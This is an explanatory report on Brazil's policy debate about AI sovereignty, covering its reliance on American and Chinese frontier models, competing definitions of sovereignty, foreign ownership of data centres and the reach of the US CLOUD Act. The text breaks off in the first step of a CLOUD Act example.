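# Brazil's debate on frontier AI and its dependence on foreign-controlled systems

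## Who controls frontier AI, and who decides AI policy in Brazil

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A few companies build them, nearly all American or Chinese. Brazil, with more than 200 million people, has no frontier developer, but Brazilians use these systems widely. By 2025 about 50 million of them, 32% of the country's internet users, had tried a generative AI tool, according to survey figures collected in *Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Executive Branch* (Santos, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026). Among internet users in the richest class, 69% had tried one, compared with 16% in the poorest. Among companies with ten or more workers, 13% used AI in 2024.

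Most of this use depends on companies abroad, and in 2026 that dependence became a public issue. In April the American developer Anthropic limited access to a model with strong hacking abilities to a chosen group of organisations, under Project Glasswing. In June the United States government ordered two models closed to foreigners for 18 days. Brazilian officials, legislators, scholars and companies have since argued about what the country risks and what it could do. Their argument depends on how AI models reach their users and which Brazilian institution has power over what.

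### Models, weights and the off switch

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model can lose the label within months as newer ones overtake it. "General" means that a single model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a contract, writing software, translating a letter and reading a chart.

To make such a model, a developer starts with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers. The network takes in a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. A training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the next prediction a little better. This goes on for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The final numbers, called weights, contain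 nearly everything the developer paid for, and they are stored as computer files that anyone with access can copy.

Running a finished model is a separate step from training it and costs far less. Software converts a user's request into numbers, passes them through the weights and converts the result back into text. Anyone who holds the weights and has powerful enough machines can do this, while everyone else has to ask someone who holds them.

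Under hosted access, the developer keeps the weights and lets customers use the model over the internet. When a civil servant in Brasília types a question into a chatbot, the program sends it to a data centre with a key that identifies the account. The machines there check the key, run the model and send back an answer. The developer can therefore end the service for one customer, one country or everyone by refusing their keys, without touching anything in Brazil. If a separate cloud company owns the machines, it can cut the service too, and a government with legal power over either company can order that company to cut it. Moving the data centre to São Paulo would shorten the distance the data travels and might bring the building under Brazilian law, but a foreign company would still hold the weights and the list of valid keys.

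With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the files, and a Brazilian university, bank or ministry can download them and run the model on its own servers without an internet connection. The people who run those servers can switch off that copy, but neither the developer nor its government can.

Open-weight models give users more control, but that control has limits. Large models need expensive servers with imported chips, and an organisation that rents those servers from a foreign cloud company can have its access cut off by that company. The developer can also stop publishing new weights, leaving users with a model that still works but slowly falls behind. Someone who uses an open-weight model through the developer's own website has hosted access like any other customer, because the developer controls that copy of the model. Developers also often release the weights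 without the training data or training code, so users can run and adapt the model but can't rebuild it.

### The developers and the governments above them

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based in London, but its parent company is Californian. Meta and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, are also American. All of these companies are subject to US law, including export control, which restricts the transfer of goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. They offer their best models mainly as hosted services.

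The best open-weight models are Chinese. Their best-known developers, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are subject to Chinese law, and their models trail the leading American ones by some months. A Brazilian organisation that cares about control can therefore have a slightly weaker model that nobody abroad can withdraw, but it has no assurance that the Chinese government will allow the release of the next one.

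The US government's power over Brazilians' access to AI chatbots was theoretical until mid-2026. According to *GPT-5.6 e Claude Fable 5* (Salvatico, 2026), an article for the Brazilian technology site Canaltech, the US government evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 before their wide release, a kind of scrutiny no earlier AI model had faced. Export controls from the US Commerce Department then kept Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. Salvatico saw the episode as a possible turning point, after which the US government treats frontier models as national security assets. Two models in one summer are thin evidence of a settled policy, but they show that the legal power exists and that officials will use it.

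### Who decides in Brazil

Brazil has no AI ministry and, so far, no general AI law. Authority is spread across the federal government, and a single decision can involve five or six bodies.

The president appoints the ministers and signs the decrees that direct the federal administration. The president can also issue a provisional measure, which takes effect as law at once but lapses after roughly four months unless Congress approves it. Within the presidency, the Casa Civil, or chief-of-staff office, settles differences among ministries, and the Institutional Security Office (GSI) is responsible for federal information security. GSI sets the rules that federal bodies must follow when they put data in a commercial cloud, and it houses the team that coordinates the response to attacks on government networks. Dealing with the risks from a foreign model that can find software flaws quickly would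 therefore fall mainly to GSI.

The Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation (MCTI) is responsible for research and much of the funding. It leads the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), the federal investment programme for AI, and works with Finep, a public agency that finances research and innovation.

The Ministry of Management and Innovation in Public Services is responsible for the government's own use of AI. Its Digital Government Secretariat coordinates an Artificial Intelligence Center, which is part of the National Data Infrastructure created by a 2024 decree. The center relies on two state-owned IT companies for computing and nationwide rollout: Serpro, the federal data-processing service, and Dataprev, which processes social security data. Enap, a national school of public administration, trains the staff.

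Santos and colleagues, who are officials of the management ministry, give an example of how these institutions work together. Since 2023 MCTI, Finep, Enap's AI laboratory and the Artificial Intelligence Center have run three calls for Brazilian start-ups to solve problems inside public bodies. The first call included the regulator of private health insurance and the health surveillance agency, with projects to partly automate the sorting of complaints and authorisation documents. Later calls included the tax authority, a public hospital in Porto Alegre and the social security institute. The 25 projects shared about R$80 million from the national science fund, a little over R$3 million each on average.

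The same officials have the best count of how far AI has spread in the federal executive. In November 2025, 234 federal bodies answered the ministry's annual questionnaire. They reported 182 AI systems in operation, up from 117 a year earlier, with 144 more in pilots and 341 under study. Only 58 bodies, a quarter of those that answered, had a working system. As obstacles, 187 bodies cited a lack of money, 170 cited trouble hiring or keeping skilled people, and 165 cited insufficient digital infrastructure. The government aims to train 115,000 federal employees by the end of 2026 and had trained 28,000 by the beginning of that year.

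When asked how they obtain AI suited to their needs, 127 bodies named development by their own staff, 61 named private contractors, and 51 named public companies such as Serpro and Dataprev. These answers describe who builds the applications but do not measure independence, because an application written by civil servants can still send every request to a model in a foreign company's data centre. The published results do not include the number of the 182 systems that run on weights held by a Brazilian body, which would help show who can switch them off.

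Outside the ministries, two regulators have powers of their own. The national data protection authority (ANPD) enforces the general data protection law of 2018. It can fine companies or order them to stop processing personal data, including foreign companies that handle the data of people in Brazil. Because its powers concern personal data, disputes about who may buy a model, or for how long, mostly fall outside them. The Senate-passed version of PL 2338, the proposed general law on AI, would also make ANPD the coordinator of AI regulation across sectors. The Central Bank supervises banks and payment companies, operates the instant payment system Pix, and sets conditions for financial institutions that use outside cloud suppliers to store and process data. Its governor and directors have served fixed four-year terms since a 2021 law made the bank autonomous, and the term of the current governor,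 Gabriel Galípolo, runs to the end of 2028.

A judicial council, rather than a minister, writes the rules for AI use in the courts. Santos and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 68% of judicial bodies reported using AI, a higher share than in any other branch of government.

Congress makes the laws that bind private companies. It has two houses, the Senate with 81 members and the Chamber of Deputies with 513. Both must approve a bill, which then goes to the president to sign or veto. Congress can override a veto with the votes of 257 deputies and 41 senators.

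### The October 2026 election

Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of the Workers' Party, president since 2023, won re-election in a runoff on 25 October 2026. With 99.99% of the votes counted, he had 51.79% of the valid vote to 48.21% for Senator Flávio Bolsonaro of the Liberal Party, according to Xinhua's *Lula declares victory in Brazil's presidential runoff; Flavio Bolsonaro refuses to concede* (2026). Bolsonaro, the son of former president Jair Bolsonaro, had led the first round on 4 October by 47.03% to 45.16%. Lula was the first presidential candidate to win the runoff after trailing in the first round, according to the Senate news service's *Lula é reeleito para quarto mandato de presidente* (2026). The new term begins on 5 January 2027.

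Flávio Bolsonaro has not accepted his defeat. On the afternoon of the runoff, Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin extended voting to 7 p.m. wherever the polls were still open, because Lula's campaign had complained of failures in voter transport. Bolsonaro argued that this treated voters unequally and announced a request for annulment, as the same news service reported in *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026). His own campaign had also asked for longer hours, because of rain in two states. Eighteen cases between the candidates were pending in the electoral courts at the end of October, according to VEJA's *O ‘terceiro turno’ entre Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no TSE* (2026), and some could last for years. The cases have not delayed the calendar. On 4 December the Superior Electoral Court unanimously approved Lula's campaign accounts, clearing the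 way for his formal certification on 10 December, according to RedeTV!'s *Julgamento unânime do TSE destrava diplomação de Lula e Alckmin* (2026).

Lula's victory means continuity in the executive's AI policy. He may change ministers, but the president who launched the PBIA will continue to direct GSI, MCTI and the management ministry. The clearest effect is on the government's tender for an AI supercomputer, which is meant to rank among the world's ten largest and to depend on no single supplier. Two days after the first round, with Bolsonaro ahead, The Brazilian Report's *Brazil's AI supercomputer tender, decoded* (2026) warned that the next president could undo the project. Lula, who began it, will now be that president. In his victory speech he also called for stronger digital regulation and said that Brazil was no one's backyard, but he was talking about foreign interference through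 digital platforms, so the speech is weak evidence of a programme for frontier models.

Congress moved the other way. Bolsonaro's Liberal Party grew from 98 deputies to 121 and Lula's Workers' Party from 65 to 70, while the left as a whole will hold 24% of the Chamber, according to Jornal de Brasília's *PL cresce de 98 para 121 deputados e avança sobre o centrão* (2026). (PL is the party's abbreviation, but in bill names such as PL 2338 it stands for *projeto de lei*, "bill".) The Liberal Party is projected to hold 28 Senate seats, as Passos (2026) reported in *Nova correlação de forças dá ao PL maior capacidade de pressão*. Its 121 deputies are fewer than half of the 257 needed for a majority in the Chamber, so it will have to win over the centre parties for each vote, as Curvello (2026) pointed out in *Câmara*. The opposition majority that analysts described on the Chamber's own news site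 therefore depends on those parties. Lula will have to win them over too. The centre parties, known collectively as the Centrão, bargain over budgets and posts with whoever governs, and their votes will probably decide any AI law.

From January 2027 the government can decide by decree and purchase order which models ministries buy, where they keep data, what security they require and how they spend money already in the budget. New duties for private developers, tax breaks for data centres and larger budgets need approval from Congress, which Lula does not control. The new deputies and senators take their seats on 1 February. If the outgoing Congress does not finish work on PL 2338, the bill will pass to the new one, because it began in the Senate and the Chamber's rules exempt Senate bills from the shelving that many others face at the end of a term.

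### Main dates, 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduces PL 2338 |
| July 2024 | The federal government presents the PBIA |
| December 2024 | The Senate passes PL 2338 and sends it to the Chamber of Deputies |
| September 2025 | Lula signs a provisional measure for Redata, a special tax regime for data centres |
| April 2026 | Anthropic limits its Claude Mythos Preview model to Project Glasswing partners |
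| June 2026 | The United States orders two models, one of them Claude Fable 5, closed to foreigners; the order lasts 18 days |
| 4 October 2026 | Brazilians elect a new Congress; Flávio Bolsonaro leads the first presidential round |
| Early October 2026 | The rules of the federal AI supercomputer tender are public |
| 25 October 2026 | Lula wins the runoff |
| 10 December 2026 | Date set for the formal certification of Lula's victory |

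## What sovereignty means in the Brazilian AI debate

AI sovereignty, broadly defined, is a state's capacity to decide how and under what rules people and institutions in its territory use AI. Few people in the Brazilian debate would object to that definition, but there is disagreement about what the capacity consists of and whether the state should hold it. The disagreement matters in practice because governments and cloud companies use the word "sovereignty" for projects that would give Brazil very different degrees of control.

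Sovereignty traditionally means supreme authority over a territory. Brazil formally has that authority over AI, since Congress could pass a law regulating every chatbot in the country. But such a law would not keep a hospital's diagnostic software running if a foreign supplier withdrew it. In *Soberania digital, infraestruturas críticas e geoeconomia da inteligência artificial*, a legal and economic essay of June 2026, Raymundo Campos Neto separates formal sovereignty, the right to make rules, from functional sovereignty, the ability to make them work on the technical systems a country relies on. Each definition below is an attempt to specify what functional sovereignty requires.

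### Belli's eight layers

Luca Belli, a law professor at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, has given the most detailed Brazilian account of AI sovereignty. In *Exploring the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE) of Brazil*, Belli (2023) defined it as a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop" AI systems while keeping control, agency and self-determination over them. He argued that regulation is only one of eight "enablers", or layers, and that a country weak in the others risks becoming a digital colony. He examined each layer in Brazil, and revised the list in 2025 and 2026.

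| Layer in 2023 | Belli's verdict on Brazil in 2023 | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Advanced open-data policy and a modern data protection law, but embryonic enforcement; a few foreign companies collect much of the personal data | Data | Data |
| Algorithmic governance | A pioneer of free software from 2003, until the Temer government reversed the policy in 2016; inconsistent support for the software industry | Software and algorithmic capacity | Software and models |
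| Computational capacity | No overall grade; two US companies supplied education platforms without saying how they complied with Brazilian data law | Computing capacity | Hardware and infrastructure |
| Meaningful connectivity | The connected population doubled in a decade, but more than 70% of it mainly had access to a few sponsored apps | Meaningful connectivity | Meaningful connectivity |
| Reliable electrical power | Among the best-placed countries, with 70% to 80% of energy needs met from renewables; poor planning and exposure to drought | Energy and mineral resources | Energy and mineral resources |
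| Digitally literate population | A promising new education policy, but only for the young | Human resources | "Humanware": digital literacy and cognitive resilience |
| Cybersecurity | Many sector rules and a better international ranking, but no general law and no national agency | Cybersecurity risks | Cybersecurity |
| Appropriate regulatory framework | An AI bill under discussion, which could prove ineffective without detailed rules and a capable regulator | Resilience to foreign interference in domestic rule-making | AI safety frameworks |

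Electricity was the only layer on which Belli placed Brazil near the top. His point about connectivity concerns "zero-rating", the practice in many Brazilian mobile plans of not counting a few chosen apps, mostly social networks, towards the customer's data limit. Users stay inside those apps, so the companies behind them collect the data that others would need to train AI models. Even if a Brazilian start-up built a good assistant, poorer customers might not be able to afford the data to use it.

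*Soberania Digital e Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (Belli, Medon and colleagues, 2025) defines sovereignty as the capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI, with "regulate" replacing the earlier "muster". It also extends sovereignty beyond states to companies and groups of individuals. The definition of the eighth layer has kept changing. One passage describes it as a law able to control AI's risks, another as resistance to foreign lobbying over Brazilian rules, and by 2026 it had become AI safety frameworks. All three are reasonable aims, but the changes suggest a checklist drawn up from experience, without a principle for deciding what belongs on it. The layers are also unweighted, so if Brazil improves its schools while its dependence on foreign chips deepens, the framework provides no way to tell whether the country has become more sovereign.

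*Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) added three "pillars" that apply across the layers. Agency is the power to make choices that matter while depending on others, such as changing suppliers or imposing conditions on them. Interoperability makes changing suppliers possible, because a ministry can leave one company if its records and programs also work on another's system. This helps only if a second company exists, so Belli pairs open standards with industrial policy. Openness, meaning code and models that others can reuse, lowers the cost of entry. Belli warns that openness can also backfire, because large firms fold open components into closed products, and a state without staff able to modify or audit open technology remains a passive consumer.

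### The science ministry's discussion paper

*Soberania Digital no Brasil*, a discussion paper prepared in May 2026 with help from MCTI's technical staff, carries a notice that its opinions are Belli's alone and not necessarily the ministry's. He wrote it as an independent consultant and used generative AI tools to condense his earlier publications. It therefore restates his own view for policymakers, and its agreement with the eight layers is not additional evidence for them. Officials have nonetheless shown interest in his work. Science minister Luciana Santos and management minister Esther Dweck contributed opening texts to his 2026 book on the subject, and the draft national science strategy treats digital sovereignty as a strategic aim.

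The proposed "Brazilian digital stack" has six layers: data, algorithms and models, computing infrastructure, connectivity infrastructure, mineral and energy resources, and a cross-cutting layer of training and governance. In computing, a stack is a set of components in which each level relies on the one below it. A chatbot, for example, needs a model, which needs servers, which need chips and power. The metaphor helps officials see why a strict data law can achieve little if the data are stored on a system they cannot inspect. Belli concedes that the metaphor also makes the layers look more separate than they are and can reduce political conflicts to technical management.

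Belli's division of sovereignty into three parts is more useful for a purchasing office. Legal sovereignty means that sensitive or strategic data stay under Brazilian law alone. Technical sovereignty means that outsiders can audit a system and that its owner can move it elsewhere, with full documentation. Operational sovereignty covers who has access, what backup exists and which contract terms prevent an outside supplier from interrupting the service. Belli proposes a certification scheme based on these three parts, with stricter demands for riskier uses. He leaves the criteria and measurements to a future study, so nobody can yet use the scheme to pass or fail a particular cloud.

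In his view, the weakest layers had changed little since 2023. Brazil still had no cybersecurity law or national cybersecurity agency, and only about 22% of the population had fast, unrestricted internet access.

Belli and his colleagues also base technological sovereignty on Article 219 of the 1988 Constitution, which makes the domestic market part of the national heritage and directs the state to encourage it, partly for the sake of the country's "technological autonomy". This is a stronger constitutional basis than most countries have. But the article leaves the means to federal law, so it supports a state cloud, a subsidy for start-ups and a preference for open software equally well.

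### Campos Neto and critical dependencies

Campos Neto begins with the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models. He defines digital sovereignty as the institutional capacity to govern critical digital dependencies. Any open economy depends on foreigners for many things, and most of these dependencies are harmless. A dependency becomes critical when the state can no longer keep an essential public function running without the permission, tolerance or political stability of someone else.

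He divides the capacity into four dimensions:

- **Decisional:** the political community chooses what its digital infrastructure is for, within the Constitution.
- **Operational:** no supplier, foreign sanction or technical failure can stop an essential service without a fallback.
- **Economic:** foreign platforms do not extract all the value that Brazilian data, payments and applications create.
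- **Epistemic:** the state and society can understand, audit and contest systems that classify people or automate decisions.

The approach is selective. A ministry's information page needs little protection, while health records, biometric databases, court systems and Central Bank operations need a great deal. Campos Neto calls the protected core a "sovereign minimum" and argues that a country with limited money has to choose it deliberately. His definition has an advantage over the layered framework because an official can apply it to one contract at a time without grading the whole country. It also leaves the hard decision to whoever lists the critical systems. He says the classification should be technical, legal and open to revision, but he does not say which of the several possible bodies in Brazil's divided administration should make it.

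### Popular digital sovereignty

Belli and Campos Neto look mainly to public institutions. The technology section of the Homeless Workers' Movement (MTST), a Brazilian housing movement, instead promotes popular digital sovereignty, which means control by the communities that use a technology or supply its data and labour. By this standard, users gain no control when a government replaces an American chatbot with one from a São Paulo company.

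Popular sovereignty addresses a danger that a purely national definition can miss. India built public systems for identity, payments and documents that many Brazilians admire, but Belli notes that they concentrated power and information in a few state and semi-state bodies, so that one leak could harm millions of people. Campos Neto sees the same danger and proposes to limit it through courts, independent agencies and a right to contest decisions, while supporters of popular sovereignty want to take part in making the decisions.

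Popular control is limited by scale. A housing movement or co-operative can run a small open-weight model and decide what to use it for, but it cannot train a frontier model or guarantee that banks or the electricity grid will keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws. Popular control is therefore a better answer to who should govern an application than to how a country survives a cut-off.

### Managed interdependence

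Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), writing for the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, are more sceptical. In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, they treat sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies for making more independent decisions about critical AI infrastructure. They find complete control of the stack infeasible for almost any country, because minerals, chips, networks, data and talent come from different places and a few suppliers dominate several steps. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, picks those it can realistically reduce, spreads its purchases over several suppliers and allies, and requires portability in its standards and contracts.

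They worry more than the Brazilian authors about the risks of pursuing sovereignty. A national system may perform worse than a foreign one, split the market into incompatible parts or leave the state with expensive equipment that few people use. Their map of countries that lead in at least one layer includes Indonesia and South Africa but not Brazil, whereas Belli counts Brazil's critical minerals and renewable energy as strategic assets. The two judgements are compatible because a country can have strategic resources without leading a supply chain.

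The report discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the chipmaker TSMC fund Brookings, and that the first four or their subsidiaries also fund the Brussels centre. It states that donations did not influence the findings. These companies would lose business if governments built their own clouds, so the warnings about wasted public investment deserve some caution. But the central finding also has support from Belli, who has spent years criticising dependence on the same companies, yet calls self-sufficiency impossible for most countries and speaks of governing "strategic interdependence".

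A Brazilian ministry could follow the advice to use different suppliers by dividing its work among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. This would protect it against one company's failure or price rise, but give it little protection against an order from the US government, which has legal power over all three. To manage that risk, Brazil would need a supplier outside US jurisdiction or a model it can run itself.

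### Self-sufficiency, data localisation, cybersecurity and protectionism

The definitions distinguish sovereignty from self-sufficiency, which means producing domestically everything a country uses. Campos Neto points out that a state may own equipment it cannot operate, audit or update. A state that makes none of the parts may still be free to act if it has skilled staff, spare capacity and a real option to change supplier.

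Pix, the Central Bank's instant payment system, is the favourite Brazilian example of sovereignty. According to Belli and colleagues, round-the-clock instant electronic payments previously had to go through the Visa and Mastercard networks, at 3% to 5% per transaction. The Central Bank now sets the rules of a common system on which private companies compete, although Brazilians use it on phones with many foreign parts. Pix shows that public control can coexist with imported technology. It is a less encouraging model for frontier AI, because payment software is well understood and a central bank can afford it, while frontier models are expensive and soon outdated.

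Data localisation, the requirement to store data inside the country, can help a Brazilian court or regulator reach the servers. But Campos Neto considers the resulting sovereignty only apparent when a foreign company administers the servers and holds the encryption keys, since laws such as the US CLOUD Act can compel an American company to hand over data it stores abroad.

Cybersecurity, the protection of systems against intrusion and disruption, overlaps with sovereignty but is not the same. A foreign supplier may defend a ministry's network better than the ministry could, yet still be able to cut off its service. The supplier can also cause failures itself. Belli and colleagues cite the American security company CrowdStrike, whose inadequately tested update caused computer outages around the world. A server under full Brazilian control can also be insecure if its security updates are years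 behind.

Campos Neto defines sovereignty as protecting the buyer's ability to leave a supplier, whereas protectionism shields domestic sellers from foreign competition. A Brazilian company with a secret data format can lock in a ministry as thoroughly as an American one. He argues that a nationality requirement for low-risk services would raise costs and lower quality without increasing sovereignty. Belli's paper for MCTI separates the two ideas less sharply, recommending that public purchasing favour national companies as well as open and auditable systems. The case for favouring national companies is that they learn by winning contracts and later give the state an alternative supplier. If they never become good enough, the policy will have protected an industry without reducing the dependence.

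### Three test cases

The table applies each definition to three concrete systems to make the differences clearer. The verdicts are inferred from the definitions and the facts given here. The cited sources do not assess these exact cases, though Belli's 2026 essay comes close on the data centre.

| Definition | São Paulo data centre run by a US company | Brazilian model trained on imported chips | Chinese open-weight model on a Brazilian government server |
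|---|---|---|---|
| Belli, 2026 essay | Fails if it ties the user to one foreign provider | Passes on models, remains dependent on hardware | Passes if Brazilian staff can audit and adapt it |
| Belli, paper for MCTI | Fails for sensitive data if foreign law reaches the operator | Passes if auditable, portable and well documented | Passes on law and operation, only partly on audit |
| Campos Neto | Acceptable for ordinary uses; fails for critical ones if the operator controls keys and continuity | Passes if its users can run, audit and replace it | Strong operationally, weak epistemically |
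| Popular digital sovereignty | Fails | Fails if one company makes all the decisions | Fails unless users share in the decisions |
| Tanner and colleagues | Acceptable with a workable exit | Acceptable if the performance justifies the cost | Acceptable as one source among several |

A ministry might keep health records in the São Paulo data centre and use a hosted model there to summarise them. Brazilian law covers the building, but the operator's parent company is also subject to American law. Brazilian-held encryption keys would protect the records in storage, but a model normally has to process a record unencrypted to summarise it, so encryption protects records less when AI is used on them than when they are only stored. Belli lists local clouds that depend on foreign providers among the projects labelled "sovereign" that don't build agency. Under Tanner and colleagues' more permissive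 approach, the ministry would still need to be able to move its records and programs elsewhere.

The Brazilian model has a different weakness, its dependence on imported chips. If a company in Brazil trained the model, holds the weights and runs it on its own machines, a foreign ban on chip exports to Brazil would not stop the chips already installed. The ban would affect the company only when it needed replacements or wanted to train a larger model. That leaves time to look for alternatives, which users of hosted access may not have. Belli accepts this sort of dependence, since he defines agency in hardware as a secure position in the supply chain and does not ask for full domestic production. Quality is a harder question. If the model makes more mistakes than a foreign one, a hospital that uses it accepts worse summaries in exchange for independence, and none of the definitions sets a limit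 on how much worse they can be.

Nobody in China can switch off the open-weight model on the government server, so the larger problem is limited knowledge of the model. Brazilian auditors can test how it behaves, but without the training data they cannot trace why, and tests may miss a flaw or political slant that appears only in rare situations. Belli is wary of "national" systems built on models that outsiders control. An open-weight model only partly fits that description, because its developer controls the model series but not the copy in Brasília. On his terms, the system's sovereignty depends on whether the government employs people who can examine and modify that copy.

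A model's nationality is a poor guide to how much sovereignty it gives Brazil. A Chinese model running in a government machine room is safer than an American model hosted in São Paulo if the aim is to keep a service running when foreign access is cut off. A well-documented Brazilian model would be better than either for understanding how a system came to behave as it does.

### The charge that the word is too vague

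Even Belli, who defends the term, calls digital and AI sovereignty "conceptually fluid and operationally elusive". Belli and colleagues trace the official debate to 2011, when the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a group led by China and Russia, proposed a code of conduct on information security that included an authoritarian idea of internet sovereignty. By their account, the term became respectable only in 2020, when European leaders adopted it to mean strategic autonomy. People can therefore use the same word to justify censorship, a public payment system or a subsidy for chips.

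Appeals to sovereignty can also support conflicting policies in Brazil, so a minister's promise of sovereignty doesn't tell people which policies to expect. Tax breaks for data centres may bring in foreign operators, while a preference for Brazilian-owned clouds would keep those operators out of public contracts. A national data network would give the state more data to use, and supporters of popular sovereignty could object to it for that reason.

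Belli and Campos Neto both warn of "sovereignty-washing", in which a supplier sells a local data centre or a special contract as sovereign while control over the system stays abroad. The label is useful to suppliers because the visible part of sovereignty, a building in Brazil, is the easiest to provide.

Both respond by making the claim testable. Belli would ask whether a project increases the country's ability to make independent choices, reduces lock-in, and keeps systems open without creating new vulnerabilities. Campos Neto is stricter. For critical functions, he would not call a cloud or AI service sovereign if it fails checks on who controls access, where the keys are, who the subcontractors are, whether the customer can move its data out, and what happens if the supplier stops providing the service. A purchasing officer can verify most of these from a contract and a technical inspection.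 The checks would expose the emptiest sales claims, but they do not resolve political choices such as whether to favor cheaper services now or a domestic industry later.

Another objection is that sovereignty will split the internet into incompatible national pieces and make everyone poorer. Campos Neto accepts this objection where sovereignty means closure, censorship or deliberate incompatibility, but rejects it for his own version, which relies on open standards and international cooperation. His answer works for sovereignty as he defines it, but governments can use the word without adopting his conditions.

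## Foreign suppliers and foreign law in Brazil's digital infrastructure

Whether dependence on a foreign supplier is critical, in Campos Neto's sense, depends largely on how long people can do without the function it supports and how long switching suppliers would take. A ministry that uses an American chatbot to draft letters could write them without it the same afternoon, so its dependence is ordinary. A hospital network that keeps its admissions records in one company's cloud might cope with only an hour's interruption but need a year to move.

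Dependence on a foreign supplier can be manageable if the supplier gives enough notice of changes. *O setor de data centers no Brasil* (Marques and Oliveira, 2025) describes how the Federal University of Juiz de Fora began storing data with Google in 2015 under an offer of free, unlimited space. In 2021, when the university had about 700 terabytes stored there, Google announced a limit of 100 terabytes. Four years later, the university announced that its Google account would be permanently deleted. Google had by then received a fine of about R$1 million, but the university still lost the account. With four weeks' notice instead of four years, it could have lost data it had no time to copy.

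The damage from an outage also depends on when it happens. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, processes the data of millions of applicants to Sisu, the national system that assigns places at public universities. An outage during the week of applications could delay admissions across the country, though in a quiet month it would inconvenience only a few administrators.

A technical failure can also cut off services, without any action by a hostile government. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, hit banks, airlines and messaging apps around the world and disrupted government services in Britain, according to *Brazil is Learning Achieving Tech Sovereignty is Easier Said Than Done* (Martins, 2025).

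### How much of the infrastructure is foreign

The available figures mostly show how much of Brazil's infrastructure is foreign, which is easier to count than what would stop working without the foreign part. The best-known figure comes from Marques and Oliveira of the Federal University of Minas Gerais, who concluded that 16 companies, 14 of them multinationals, control 69% of the country's data centres.

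Brazil has no official public register of these companies, so Marques and Oliveira used Data Center Map, a website that lists facilities by country. In 2025 it listed 163 data centres in Brazil, run by 71 companies. The researchers then checked the companies' websites to find where each had its headquarters and whether it belonged to a larger group. Sixteen companies ran 116 of the 163 sites, or 71%, so the published percentage is slightly off. The two Brazilian companies among the 16 are Algar Telecom and Megatelecom. Ascenty had the most sites, with 26, followed by Scala with 16 and Elea with 9. Of the ten companies with the most sites, the researchers class eight as American, one as Spanish and one as Brazilian.

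Those nationalities are approximate. The researchers class Cirion as American, for example, although one of its two listed owners is the Australian pension fund AustralianSuper. They acknowledge they could not trace all the capital in the sector. They also counted buildings, so a small site has the same weight as a huge one.

A bigger difficulty is that the owner of a data centre often doesn't run the computers in it. In colocation, the owner supplies space, electricity and cooling, and customers bring their own servers. A Brazilian bank with locked machines in an Ascenty building depends on an American landlord, but the landlord can't read its data. AWS can also rent space from a Brazilian owner and keep full control of everything on its servers. The 69% figure is therefore weak evidence about who controls the data, though it is good evidence about who owns the buildings.

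Data traffic is less concentrated in foreign hands. Marques and Oliveira cite a 2024 study by Anatel, the telecommunications regulator, in which four multinational operators carried 43.8% of Brazil's data traffic. Another 39.4% passed through IX.br, a network of exchange points run by the Brazilian body that manages the country's internet addresses. IX.br has, however, relied on Ascenty and the Finnish company Nokia to expand. Anatel saw free and fair competition and no need to intervene. Marques and Oliveira accuse it of serving private interests, but the two sides are partly addressing different questions, since companies can compete hard on price and still all be subject to US law.

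Brazil depends even more on foreign suppliers for the equipment inside the buildings. According to a study by the Brazilian Agency for Industrial Development that Marques and Oliveira summarise, domestic production is mostly limited to ordinary industrial equipment, such as fire protection, power distribution and some cooling systems. The large operators import servers and network equipment. In *Índice de soberania digital*, Silveira and Xiong (2025) name HP, Dell and the Chinese company Lenovo as the three main server suppliers and find only one Brazilian company, Positivo, in the top ten.

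Silveira and Xiong also grade Brazil's independence on a scale from 1, for a country that has not yet treated the matter as a concern, to 5, for one with little or no external dependence. They give Brazil 3 for data protection law, 2 for basic hardware and 1 for domestic data storage. The reason for the 1 is that no general law requires data to be stored in Brazil, and governments, courts and universities host data abroad. The grades are their own judgements, and the scale mixes awareness of a problem with the ability to solve it. The 1 for storage also seems too harsh by their own definition, since federal rules at the time kept secret information out of private clouds. Silveira and Xiong recommend cooperation with China, which would spread the dependence over two foreign governments without necessarily reducing it.

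Martins cites a July 2025 study by researchers at the University of São Paulo, the University of Brasília and Fundação Getulio Vargas. They found that Brazil had spent more than R$23 billion since 2014, or roughly R$2 billion a year, on software, cloud and security licences from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But price is a poor guide to which services are critical. For example, the university's Google storage in Juiz de Fora was free and would have added nothing to the total.

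Use of foreign AI services is widespread but, so far, mostly shallow. Most of the 50 million Brazilians who had tried a generative AI tool by 2025 probably used foreign ones. If a chatbot became unavailable, few essential functions would be likely to stop, because the people who did the work before are still there. Dependence becomes more serious when an organisation dismisses those people or redesigns its work so that nobody can do it without AI, a change that user counts don't measure.

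### How the CLOUD Act reaches a server in São Paulo

A foreign government can also exploit a dependence by reading the data, without interrupting anything. The US CLOUD Act of March 2018 concerns this power. Before it passed, a dispute between American prosecutors and Microsoft over emails on a server in Ireland had reached the Supreme Court. The act ended the dispute by making the server's location irrelevant.

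Suppose a Brazilian company keeps its email with an American cloud provider in São Paulo and becomes part of a US criminal investigation. The request would go through these steps:

1. American investigators ask a US judge for a warrant for the contents of the account. For some other records, such as subscriber details, a weaker order is enough.
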